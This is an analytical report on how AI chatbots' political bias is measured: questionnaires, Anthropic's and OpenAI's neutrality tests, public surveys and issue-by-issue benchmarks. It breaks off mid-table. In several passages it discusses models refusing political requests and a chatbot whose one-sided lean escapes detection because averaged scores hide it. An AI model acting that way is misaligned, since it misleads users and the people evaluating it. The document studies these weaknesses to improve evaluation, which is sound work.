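Maxim Lott's website TrackingAI gives the Compass to popular chatbots every day and lets visitors look up each one's answer to every question, so they can read a chatbot's view of surveillance, for example, without relying on its score. Lott considers the Compass "accurate enough" and notes that its questions have not changed for decades, which makes it easy to follow a model over time.

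But a single answer is much less reliable than a total, where random errors partly cancel out. A model that gave inconsistent answers to a third of the statements could still have a fairly steady social score, but its answer on surveillance might be one of the inconsistent ones. TrackingAI also requires chatbots to choose one of the four options, and repeats the question up to ten times if a chatbot refuses. An answer a chatbot gives only on the tenth attempt is weak evidence of what it would tell an ordinary user.

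Researchers could get better evidence by writing about ten specific questions on surveillance, with "agree" as the civil-liberties answer to some and "disagree" to others. They could also vary the wording and the order of the options, as Debevc and colleagues did. If a model's answers favored the same side throughout, the result would be hard to attribute to phrasing. Existing questionnaires have too few statements about surveillance for this test.

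Even consistent answers might not carry over to other tasks. Röttger and colleagues asked two models to write opinion pieces instead of choosing an option, and on about a third of the statements, the models usually took the side opposite to their multiple-choice answer. Sakhawat and colleagues also had their models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and the models' questionnaire scores did not significantly predict their errors. With only 26 models, that experiment could have missed a modest link, and rating news is different from advising someone on how to vote.

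A position on a map also leaves out how readily a model argues for other views. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) had models write essays on the Compass statements, first with no assigned role and then as people with extreme views. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 both started near the centre, but GPT-4's essays in the assigned roles covered 45% of the map, while DeepSeek-V2's covered only 6%. Someone who wanted help with a speech against warrantless searches might care more about that difference than about either model's own position.

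Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims about a model's opinions to the setting of the test. A researcher might then report that a chatbot accepts warrantless searches when it has to choose between "agree" and "disagree", but not that it would defend them to a user who asked for advice.

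## What the AI developers' own neutrality tests cover

Anthropic and OpenAI test their chatbots for political bias by having a model write ordinary answers and a second model grade them. Neither company uses political questionnaires for this, and OpenAI argues that multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass cover only a small part of everyday use. Grading ordinary answers can detect a lean on an issue that divides each party internally, but only if the test includes that issue and the final score does not average the result away.

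### How Anthropic grades a pair of answers

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced a treatment test of 1,350 paired prompts. They cover 150 topics and nine types of task, so each topic presumably appears once with each type. The tasks include arguing for a position, writing a persuasive essay, evaluating the evidence and telling a funny story.

The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and chooses A if the first is better, B if the second is better, or C if they are similarly helpful. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical overview that accompanies the data, defines helpfulness differently for each task. Arguments need evidence and persuasive force, stories need originality and good writing, and explanations need to be thorough, clear and accurate.

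Anthropic scores each pair using the probability that the grader, a language model, assigns to verdict C before it writes its answer. A pair counts as even-handed if that probability is above 0.5. For example, a pair passes if the grader gives A 0.35, B 0.05 and C 0.60, but fails if it gives A 0.45, B 0.10 and C 0.45. The tested model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

This score doesn't show which side a model's failures favour. A model whose failures all favour the security services gets the same score as one whose failures favour each side equally often. The grader's choice between A and B contains that information, so Anthropic could report it for each topic without running new tests.

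Anthropic also measures how often a model refuses a request and how often it acknowledges opposing views. It grades each answer separately and then averages over the pair, which can hide a difference between the two sides. A model that added caveats to every speech for a warrant requirement and to none against it would score 50% for opposing views, the same as a model that added them to half the speeches on each side. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's prompts but reported the gap between the two answers in a pair, which avoids this problem.

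### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has repeated the test on newer models, and others have run it too. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, used the public prompts to test models from several companies. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores from April, and its *System Card* (2026) gives scores from September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The October figure comes from *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site.

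| Date | Tested by | Share of pairs graded even-handed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 96%, Claude Opus 4.7 95% |
| May 2026 | Phan and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82%, Grok 4.3 53% |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 98.3%, Claude Mythos 5 94.9% |
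| October 2026 | Anthropic, as reported by The Stochastic Parrot | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 99% |

Scores from different rows are hard to compare. Grok's score fell from 96% to 53% between two versions, but the change in model may not be the only reason. Anthropic ran Grok 4 with its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and found that such instructions can noticeably affect the result. Phan and colleagues also used a different grader, GPT-5.5, for their reported results.

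Small differences between Claude models' scores mean little. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it changed how its software handled answers in unusual formats, and the scores of older models moved slightly. Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about a percentage point of one another.

The Stochastic Parrot did not find how many pairs the 99% result was based on, who or what graded them, or the margin of error. It ran its own test of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 pairs, with a judge from outside Anthropic, and the two models passed between 34 and 36 of them. This is reassuring but not very precise, because a model that passed all 36 could still fail up to about 8% of such pairs in the long run.

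### How far the graders agree

Using a Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, to grade Claude is a weakness, so Anthropic had other models grade a sample. Sonnet 4.5's verdicts on whether a pair of responses was even-handed matched those of Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 92% of the time. Human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time in a similar exercise.

These percentages partly reflect chance agreement, because most pairs pass. Two graders who approved nearly everything would usually agree even if they had not read the answers. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 if graders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.76 between the two Claude models and 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For the second comparison, this implies chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement.

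The largest disagreement was over Llama 4. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* says that GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user asked. Such an answer might say only that the issue is complex and that people disagree. Claude marked these pairs as failures. Claude's standard seems better suited to finding a hidden lean, because a user who asks for a speech in favour of warrants and gets a remark about complexity has received less help than a user on the other side who gets the speech they asked for.

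The graders broadly agree on which models are more even-handed. Scores from Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.86 across the tested models. For cross-cutting issues, grader bias is therefore probably a smaller weakness of the test than missing topics, because no grader can notice unequal treatment on a topic the prompts leave out.

### Which topics Anthropic included

Anthropic chose subjects that often come up in American political debate, dividing 60 broad categories into 150 topics. This is a more promising way to find cross-cutting issues than looking for words or policies that separate the parties, since a prominent subject can divide each party internally.

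The overview lists education policy, police reform and abortion as example categories, but it does not include a count of topics on surveillance, drugs or civil liberties. The full list is in a public file, which has not been checked for these three subjects. If the list includes a topic on warrantless searches, the nine pairs on that topic would test whether a model helps both sides equally well.

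In one pair of prompts in the public data, Anthropic describes a dispute without naming a political party. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion, reproduced on frontpage, quotes the pair's two positions on Israel's treatment of Palestinians: that it is "systematic oppression" and that it is "legitimate self-defense". Paired prompts don't need a left-right axis, so a pair on surveillance could take the same form.

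The commenter objects that the prompts sound like exam questions and that real users write angrier ones. This could matter for surveillance, where a model might write equally good essays for and against warrants but respond very differently to someone who calls the FBI a secret police force and someone who calls its critics friends of terrorists.

Researchers who write new pairs of opposing positions can easily bring the left-right axis back. Harris and colleagues reused Anthropic's 60 categories to create training material and had a model write six pairs for each. They required every pair to have one progressive and one conservative position, which works for gun control but not for warrantless searches.

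Phan and colleagues made a similar choice. Their test compares left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as socialism with capitalism and Obama with Reagan. They argue that their method would also work beyond the American left-right divide. It probably would, but someone would first have to write pairs that don't set left against right.

### What an average can hide

Even if surveillance is one of the 150 topics, it has little effect on the final score. Anthropic gives every pair equal weight, so each topic contributes two-thirds of a percentage point. Suppose a model fails all nine pairs on seven topics and passes every pair on the other 143. Its score is:

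143 / 150 ≈ 95.3%

A model that was consistently unfair to one side on seven subjects and fair on the rest would score about the same as Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7. So would a model that failed one pair in twenty at random, though most users would never notice its failures.

The next table shows how many topics a model could fail completely at various scores if its failures fell on as few topics as possible.

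| Score | Failed pairs out of 1,350 | Topics a model could fail completely |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 459 | 51 |
| 89% | about 149 | 16 |
| 95% | about 68 | 7 |
| 98.3% | about 23 | 2 |
| 99% | about 14 | 1 |

A score of 99% therefore still doesn't rule out that a model always gives worse help to people who want a warrant requirement.

These are worst cases, and one result suggests that failures can be spread across many more topics. Mythos 5.1 failed about 46 fewer pairs than Mythos 5, which Anthropic attributes to requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to convince the user. If each topic appears once with each type of task, 46 pairs of these two kinds must cover at least 23 topics. Many of Mythos 5's failures therefore probably came from how it handled certain tasks, whatever the topic. The system card does not break down the remaining failures by topic.

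Publishing the results by topic would answer the question, although readers would have to allow for chance. A model that failed 5% of pairs at random would fail at least one pair on about 55 of the 150 topics, so a single failure would mean very little. Four or more failures among a topic's nine pairs would be a reason to investigate, because if failures were independent, chance would produce any such topic in only about one run in ten.

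A chatbot that favors surveillance but shows it only when someone asks for advice would be even harder to detect. If one of the nine prompt pairs on surveillance asked for its opinion, failing that pair would lower its score by at most 0.07 percentage points. It might even pass, because the grader compares how helpful the two answers are. A well-argued "no" to a warrant requirement and an equally well-argued "yes" to warrantless searches could count as similar, even though both favor surveillance.

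Anthropic acknowledges that it weighted all topics equally and suggests that an ideal test might weight them by their importance to the public. This would make the score more representative, but it could also make the test even less sensitive to cross-cutting issues. If few people named surveillance as an important issue, for example, it would count for less than its current two-thirds of a point.

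Anthropic also acknowledges that the test covers mainly American politics and examines only one answer to one short prompt at a time. A model could treat both sides fairly in its first answer but favour one later in the conversation.

### Why Anthropic did not make the test stricter

Anthropic defends using a fairly simple test by arguing that every added criterion makes it harder for any model to pass. If both answers had to use a word like "although" within their first ten words, even balanced pairs would usually fail. But a grader that compared only the length of the answers would miss a difference in how persuasive they were, so Anthropic says it looked for something in between.

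Phan and colleagues' test checks pairs of answers for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as leaving out context or demanding more proof from one side. The grader gives each pair one of three ratings, from no bias to frequent bias, and the average becomes a consistency score. GPT-5.5 scored 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%, although both scored about 90% on Anthropic's test. The gap shows how much a model's apparent neutrality depends on what the grader looks for, but because the two scales differ, it does not measure how much bias Anthropic's test missed.

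Criteria can also conflict. Phan and colleagues gave Claude models the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic publishes for developers. The models' rhetoric became more consistent, but their answers became less helpful by roughly the same amount.

Anthropic's argument is much weaker as a reason not to add topics or report them separately. A tenth criterion would make every existing pair harder to pass, but a new topic such as drug policy wouldn't change the standard for the other pairs. The argument would apply only if a model had to do well on every topic to count as neutral, since each added topic would be another chance to fail. A developer could avoid that by publishing each topic's results without setting a pass mark.

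### What OpenAI means by five axes

OpenAI's test from October 2025 uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: liberal charged, liberal neutral, neutral, conservative neutral and conservative charged. In the neutral version on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the liberal charged version, the user asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and in the conservative charged version, the user complains that "our country is being invaded". The charged versions are much closer to the angry prompts that the Hacker News commenter wanted.

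The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls "axes". The invented examples below show how each might appear in an answer about surveillance.

| OpenAI's "axis" | Possible example |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | The chatbot puts the user's "privacy concerns" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | It answers an angry question about spying in even angrier terms |
| Personal political expression | It says that, in its own view, agents should not need a warrant |
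| Asymmetric coverage | It explains the case against warrants at length and omits the case for them |
| Political refusal | It declines to discuss the law without a good reason |

These five axes describe how a chatbot shows bias, not which political disagreements the bias concerns. A researcher could score a model on all five using only questions about taxes and learn nothing about its views on surveillance.

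OpenAI's test scores behaviours such as personal expression and asymmetric coverage. This helps with cross-cutting issues because the grader needs no left-right labels, as is also true of Anthropic's paired prompts. If OpenAI's prompts included questions about warrantless searches, a chatbot that always defended the searches would probably score badly on both behaviours. The test could therefore catch a chatbot that writes a good speech for each side but takes a side when asked for advice, which Anthropic's test might miss.

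The prompts are the weaker part, because their only political scale runs from liberal to conservative. If a test-writer wrote charged prompts about surveillance, the liberal version might ask why the FBI spies on Black activists, and the conservative version might ask why the "deep state" spies on Trump supporters. Both users would oppose surveillance. The set might include nobody who wants the agencies to have more power, in which case it would not show whether the chatbot treats those people fairly.

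The choice of topics creates a similar risk. OpenAI wanted prompts that reflect how people use ChatGPT, but it took the topics from the platforms of the major American parties (such as energy independence and immigration) and from prominent cultural issues (such as gender roles and parenting). A party has little reason to put a detailed promise in its platform on a subject that divides its members, so this method favours subjects on which at least one party has an agreed position. The 100 topics could still include warrantless searches or marijuana, if a platform mentions them or they count as cultural issues.

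### What OpenAI found

OpenAI scores bias from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. The scale is strict, since even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Bias was low on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity the most.

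When bias did appear, it was most often a personal opinion, one-sided coverage or escalating language. Bias about surveillance would most likely appear in one of the first two forms. Like Anthropic's average, the overall results do not show whether a few topics account for most of the biased responses.

OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers show signs of political bias. This figure reflects how often people ask slanted political questions more than how the model handles them. OpenAI partly attributes the low rate to the rarity of such questions. If fewer than one answer in 10,000 concerned surveillance, all of them could be biased without pushing the total above 0.01%. The percentage of biased answers within each subject would be more informative.

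### What the US government asks for

Developers have a commercial reason to concentrate on partisan bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*). The order names diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, had also accused Anthropic of promoting liberal ideology. Anthropic can answer that accusation directly with a score showing that Claude treats both sides alike, although it had begun training Claude to be even-handed in early 2024, before the order.

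The order calls for "neutral, nonpartisan" models, and the two words could mean different things. A chatbot that always defends warrantless searches is nonpartisan but not neutral. It would violate the order if support for surveillance counts as an ideological agenda, which is unclear from the passages Roytburg quotes.

Roytburg's article appeared before the guidance that followed the order, so it also leaves open whether the government has since defined neutrality in terms broader than party. If neutrality means balance between left and right, existing scores would give a company bidding for a contract much of the evidence it needs. If it covers any contested political question, the company would need results for each issue, including those on which Democrats and Republicans disagree among themselves.

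## What people see when they judge a model's answers

Researchers can also ask the public whether a chatbot's answers are slanted, instead of having another model grade them. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and collected 180,126 judgements of the answers from 10,007 Americans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

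This approach has two advantages over a questionnaire. The models write ordinary answers instead of picking an option, and researchers don't have to decide beforehand which answers are left-wing. But the respondents still describe any slant in terms of the two parties, which works poorly for an issue that divides both.

### How respondents rated the answers

Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that respondents compared two models' answers to the same question without knowing which models had written them. They said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. The researchers averaged these ratings into a slant score, with negative numbers for a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. o3 leaned towards the Democrats on 27 topics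 and neither way on three, while Gemini leaned towards the Democrats on six, the Republicans on three and neither way on 21.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models' answers on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. Hostility between the parties can't easily explain these results, since Democrats had no partisan reason to accuse a chatbot of favouring their own side.

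The researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that respondents this time rated Grok the most left-wing. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models for which Hall gives results by party.

An average score can hide disagreement among respondents. In the invented figures below, each rating counts as −1 for a Democratic slant, 0 for no slant and +1 for a Republican slant.

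| Answer | See a Democratic slant | See a Republican slant | See no slant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly left-wing | 17% | 0% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Strongly worded, mostly left-wing | 40% | 23% | 37% | −0.17 |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0 |
| Always defends surveillance | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 |

Two answers can get the same score even if 80% of respondents see a slant in one and only 10% see a slant in the other. Many people would recognise that an answer defending warrantless searches was one-sided but would have to guess which party it favoured.

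The survey could still detect this chatbot, because respondents say whether an answer is biased as well as in which direction. Grimmer mentions that the team can calculate the share of a model's responses that people consider biased. If that share were high and the average slant were near zero, there would be good reason to look for a cross-cutting issue. Other researchers can download the data and check for this pattern topic by topic.

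### Which of the topics divide both parties

Harrison and Fox Business name nine of the 30 topics: the death penalty, transgender rights, school vouchers, birthright citizenship, defunding the police, gun control, tariffs, whether Europe is an ally, and whether Russia is an ally. None of the nine is about surveillance or drugs.

School vouchers, tariffs and the death penalty are the most likely of the nine to be cross-cutting. Some rural Republicans oppose vouchers and some Democrats support them. Republican politicians were mostly sceptical of tariffs until Donald Trump embraced them. But the wording of a question matters, as it did for surveillance, so classifying these items properly would take a poll that asked supporters of both parties the same questions.

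The death penalty has the most detailed results of these three. The researchers asked the models whether the United States should abolish or keep it. The answer from Alibaba's Qwen favored abolition, partly on the grounds that execution rules out a second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Respondents rated this answer as left-wing, one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-wing, and one from Gemini as neutral.

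People could recognise bias in both directions on the death penalty, probably because they associate abolition with the left. That association makes answers easier to rate, but it doesn't establish how well the left-right label fits the issue. Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, and Republicans are a minority of the public, so many supporters must be Democrats or independents.

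### What makes an answer seem neutral

Westwood and colleagues also instructed the models to be neutral. Respondents saw less slant in the new answers, and Republicans in particular became more satisfied. These answers used words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance" more often. Gemini's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

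Careful language is only a rough sign of fairness. A chatbot could call warrantless searches a complex question, then explain the intelligence agencies' case at length and the privacy case in a sentence. Respondents who knew little about the subject might still consider the answer neutral. They would be more likely to notice the same imbalance in an answer about the death penalty, because most people have heard the main arguments.

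Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher in quality than slanted ones, including those that leaned their own way. This is encouraging for developers, who might otherwise expect users to want a chatbot that agrees with them. The ratings of slant and quality came from the same survey, though, so some people may have called an answer slanted because they thought it was bad.

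Hall argues that human judgements are also needed because AI graders, which developers use for their own tests, often disagree with Americans about which answers are slanted. But Hall told Harrison that people may see a factually correct answer as slanted or an incorrect one as neutral.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions, including some about the death penalty and whether Russia is an ally. It limited each answer to 30 words and labelled it by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, says the aim was to find out whether chatbots gave balanced responses on controversial matters.

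GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini presented both sides in the other 93%, and Claude in the other 57%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including one on transgender rights that matched Elon Musk's public position.

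Both tests found OpenAI's models the most left-leaning and Google's the least, even though one relied on thousands of survey respondents and the other on a newspaper's labels. Respondents in the 2025 survey saw DeepSeek's models as neutral on average, but the Post found that 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The Post tested a newer model and a different kind of answer, and either could explain the difference.

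The Post's labels, like other left-right labels, have no clear place for an answer that argues only for warrantless searches. They could also make a one-sided answer look balanced. For example, an answer might warn that the FBI could spy on left-wing protesters and that it could spy on Trump supporters. A newspaper could reasonably label the first argument left-leaning and the second right-leaning, and so count the answer as presenting both sides, although both oppose surveillance.

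### How much the instructions mattered

A critic of the Post's method repeated the test with the same instructions on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and got broadly similar results. He then removed the word limit, the rest of the instructions and finally some of the questions. AI models labelled the new answers. One had matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels, so the comparison is reasonably reliable.

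| Test | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No special instructions | 34% | 9% |
| No special instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit's large effect isn't surprising, since 30 words leave little room for a second point of view. The other instructions included writing at a ninth-grade level and not giving "the essay" a title. Further experiments suggested that the word "essay" might encourage a model to argue for one side, but the difference was within the margin of error. Few users give a chatbot any of these instructions, so 34% is a better guide than 80% to what GPT-5.5 normally does with these questions.

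Removing the fringe questions is a different kind of change, because it affects which answers count rather than what the model writes. The published percentages imply that each model answered 30 questions five times and that 19 questions survived the last step. GPT-5.5 therefore gave 51 left-only answers out of 150 before the fringe questions were dropped, and 15 out of 95 afterwards. The 11 discarded questions accounted for the other 36:

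36 / 55 ≈ 65%

GPT-5.5 was about four times as likely to give a left-only answer to a discarded question as to one that was kept. All 14 of Claude's left-only answers were to discarded questions.

One of the discarded questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would also reject this, so a chatbot that argues only against it sides with a consensus more than with the Democrats. Gemini was the only model in the Post's test to offer an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. This made Gemini more balanced by the Post's standard, but probably few Republicans would have felt excluded without that argument.

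An answer can also present both sides and still favor one. The critic had AI models grade answers to the 19 remaining questions more strictly, checking whether each answer preferred one side after presenting both. GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 73% of its answers, compared with 30% for Claude. The low figures in the table's last row measure only how often the models omitted the right's arguments, so they miss answers that presented both sides but leaned left.

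### A filter that can let divided issues through

The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule is a sensible way to remove positions that hardly anyone holds. It also lets in cross-cutting issues, which some other methods exclude, but only after someone has labelled one answer "left" and the other "right".

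The table applies the rule to the four invented issues from the start of this report, first with support for the policy labelled left-wing and then with opposition labelled left-wing.

| Kind of issue | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Kept if support is "left"? | Kept if opposition is "left"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 92% | 90% | No | No |
| Party-line | 90% | 10% | Yes | No |
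| Splits one party | 90% | 50% | Yes | No |
| Cross-cutting | 52% | 48% | Yes | Yes |

If the wrong answer is labeled "left", the rule rejects the question for the party-line issue and for the issue that splits a single party. For the cross-cutting issue, the question passes whichever answer is labeled "left", so the rule can't catch a wrong label. YouGov's question about monitoring gun owners, where more than 40% of each party is on each side, would also pass with either label.

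If a researcher included that question, a chatbot that always defended monitoring would get a left-only or right-only mark, depending on an arbitrary choice. With 19 questions, that choice would move about 5% of the chatbot's answers from one side of the results to the other.

The same rule could help identify cross-cutting issues. For a question to pass with both labels, at least 30% of each party must be on each side. This defines "substantial parts of both main parties" precisely, although the 30% threshold is arbitrary. YouGov's question about giving up privacy for less crime and terrorism narrowly fails because only 29% of Republicans were unwilling. Sampling error could easily explain the one-point shortfall, so researchers should treat borderline questions as uncertain.

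### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes a standard called "maximum equal approval", which favours the answer that gets the highest approval from its least satisfied camp. The standard needs no left or right labels. People can approve of an answer without agreeing with all of it, as long as it fairly includes their own view. Stray compares the standard to a quantified version of Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

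Stray considered simpler standards first. Developers could train a chatbot never to change anyone's mind, but it might then hide good arguments or lie to keep people's opinions as they were. They could require it to say only true things, but it can still mislead people by choosing which true things to mention. Asking people on each side whether their view is fairly represented checks for such omissions more directly, provided they know their own side's arguments.

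A survey's result depends on how the researcher defines the sides. Suppose each party is split evenly between supporters and opponents of warrantless searches, and a survey tests two answers about these searches. Answer X mostly makes the agencies' case, while answer Y explains both positions properly.

| Group | Approve of answer X | Approve of answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who support the searches | 95% | 68% |
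| Democrats who oppose them | 45% | 68% |
| Republicans who support the searches | 95% | 68% |
| Republicans who oppose them | 45% | 68% |
| All Democrats | 70% | 68% |
| All Republicans | 70% | 68% |

A researcher comparing only the parties would choose X, since both parties approve of it equally and at a slightly higher rate than Y. One comparing supporters with opponents would choose Y, because its lowest approval from either group is 68%, compared with 45% for X. So the same standard leads to choosing the one-sided answer, X, or the fair one, Y, depending on how the survey groups people.

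When the parties are not split in the same way, some of the problem becomes visible. If approval depends only on a person's position, the gap between the parties' approval is:

(share of Republicans who support the searches − share of Democrats who do) × (supporters' approval − opponents' approval)

If 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats supported the searches, answer X would have a party gap of 0.2 × 50 = 10 points. The unfairness would appear in the survey at a fifth of its actual size, and it would look like a bias towards Republicans. For an issue on which the parties differ by only 2 points, as they do among people with an opinion on monitoring gun owners, the gap would be 1 point, which no ordinary survey could distinguish from zero.

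### What it costs to ask more groups

Smaller groups give less precise results. If approval is near 50% and each of two groups has n people, the margin of error for the gap between them is roughly:

1.96 × √(0.5 / n)

The 2025 survey collected an average of about 250 judgements for each combination of model and topic. Splitting these equally between two parties gives 125 per group and a margin of error of about 12 points. Splitting them equally among four blocs, the two wings of each party, gives about 62 per group and a margin of about 18 points. Returning to a 12-point margin would require twice as many judgements, or around 360,000 for the whole study.

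But a researcher can find the problem with answer X without four blocs, by comparing everyone who supports the searches with everyone who opposes them. This comparison has only two groups, so it is as precise as comparing two parties of the same size. Four blocs are needed only to find out whether approval depends on party as well as position.

Grouping people by position has other drawbacks. Each respondent has to state a view on every topic they judge, preferably before reading the chatbot's answer in case it changes their mind. People without an opinion don't belong to either group. If they make up 40% of the sample, the researcher needs about 1.7 times as many people to get groups as large as if everyone had an opinion.

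Adding many groups also makes the lowest approval rate misleading. Suppose an answer's true approval rate is 60% in every group, and 600 people are surveyed. With two groups of 300, the lower result will be about 58% on average. With ten groups of 60, the lowest will be about 50% on average, by chance alone. A researcher who ignored this would conclude that the answer was unfair to some group because the survey included more groups.

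Hall told Harrison in 2025 that surveys as large as this one were too expensive to run regularly. He suggested companies could survey small groups of users and train AI models to predict such judgements, but said AI could not yet do this accurately. But a developer testing only its own model would need a much smaller survey. Collecting 250 judgements on each of 150 topics would take 37,500 judgements. If each person gave 18, the average in the 2025 study, about 2,100 people would be enough, or 3,500 if 40% had no opinion on a typical topic.

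## What issue-by-issue tests find and how they could cover divided parties

An issue-by-issue test records a model's stance on the issue itself, such as for or against legalising marijuana. The researcher compares that stance with the views of parties or voters only afterwards. Recording an answer doesn't require labelling it left or right, so a lean on a cross-cutting issue stays in the data even if a later partisan comparison misses it.

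Researchers have run tests of this kind, or similar ones, in the United States and several European countries. The results they discuss cover the death penalty, prison sentences and internet censorship in China, but not drugs or a democratic government's surveillance of its own citizens.

### IssueBench

The largest of these tests, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026), is based on what people really ask chatbots to write. The researchers grouped thousands of real requests into 212 issues and turned others into 3,916 templates, such as a request for an essay or a poem with a gap for the issue. Each issue has a neutral version ("the legalization of marijuana"), a positive one ("the legalization of marijuana being a good idea") and a negative one. Combining every template with every version of each issue gives about 2.5 million prompts, of which the researchers used 636,000.

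A grading model put each answer into one of six categories: only for, mostly for, neutral or mixed, mostly against, only against, or refusal. The researchers compared its grades with 500 of their own and found that it sometimes confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook support for opposition.

A model counted as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its answers to the neutral version fell into the same category. All ten models had one on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 issues, and on 111 of these it was for or against, not neutral. Few people would object to some of those stances, such as the ones on domestic violence and the Holocaust. But the model also wrote consistently in favour of gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, which divide Americans.

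For 20 of the issues, the researchers found matching questions on iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on political issues and give their party. They put voters and models on the same scale:

score = share in favour − share against

The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans.

Such an average leaves out how divided Democrats on the website were over the death penalty. They scored −0.04, which means that 48% supported it and 52% opposed it. The models all scored about −0.5. A left-right test would probably record the models' scores as a lean towards the Democrats, although nearly half of these Democrats supported the death penalty.

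On a cross-cutting issue, it helps to measure a model's distance from each party, not only which party is closer. Suppose Democrats score +0.04 and Republicans −0.04. A model that always writes in favour scores +1, which is 0.96 from the Democrats and 1.04 from the Republicans. A model that always writes balanced texts scores 0, which is 0.04 from both. Neither model looks partisan, but the first is far from both parties because its texts leave out the view of about half of each.

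In *IssueBench*, for example, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party on eight of the 20 issues. This can also happen on a party-line issue if a model is slightly more enthusiastic than the Democrats, so a researcher would still have to check how each party divides.

Most of the 20 issues divide the parties from each other, so they are a poor sample for finding cross-cutting leans. The study has no voter data for the other 192. Marijuana is on the full list, but the discussion of the results does not include the models' positions on it.

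### Sweden's 2026 election

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted the method to Sweden's September 2026 election. They took 97 propositions from three popular online quizzes that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined these with 77 writing tasks in Swedish and the same three framings, and collected 148,302 responses from six models that summer.

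About a dozen propositions concern crime and policing, including whether police may provoke offences to expose serious crime and whether to abolish stop-and-search zones. None is about surveillance or narcotics. The closest are a proposal to check care workers against a register of suspected offenders and one to end the state monopoly on alcohol sales.

The table shows some of the propositions on which the models differed most when the prompt asked for neither a positive nor a negative text. Scores run from −2 (entirely against) to +2 (entirely in favour).

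| Proposition | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |
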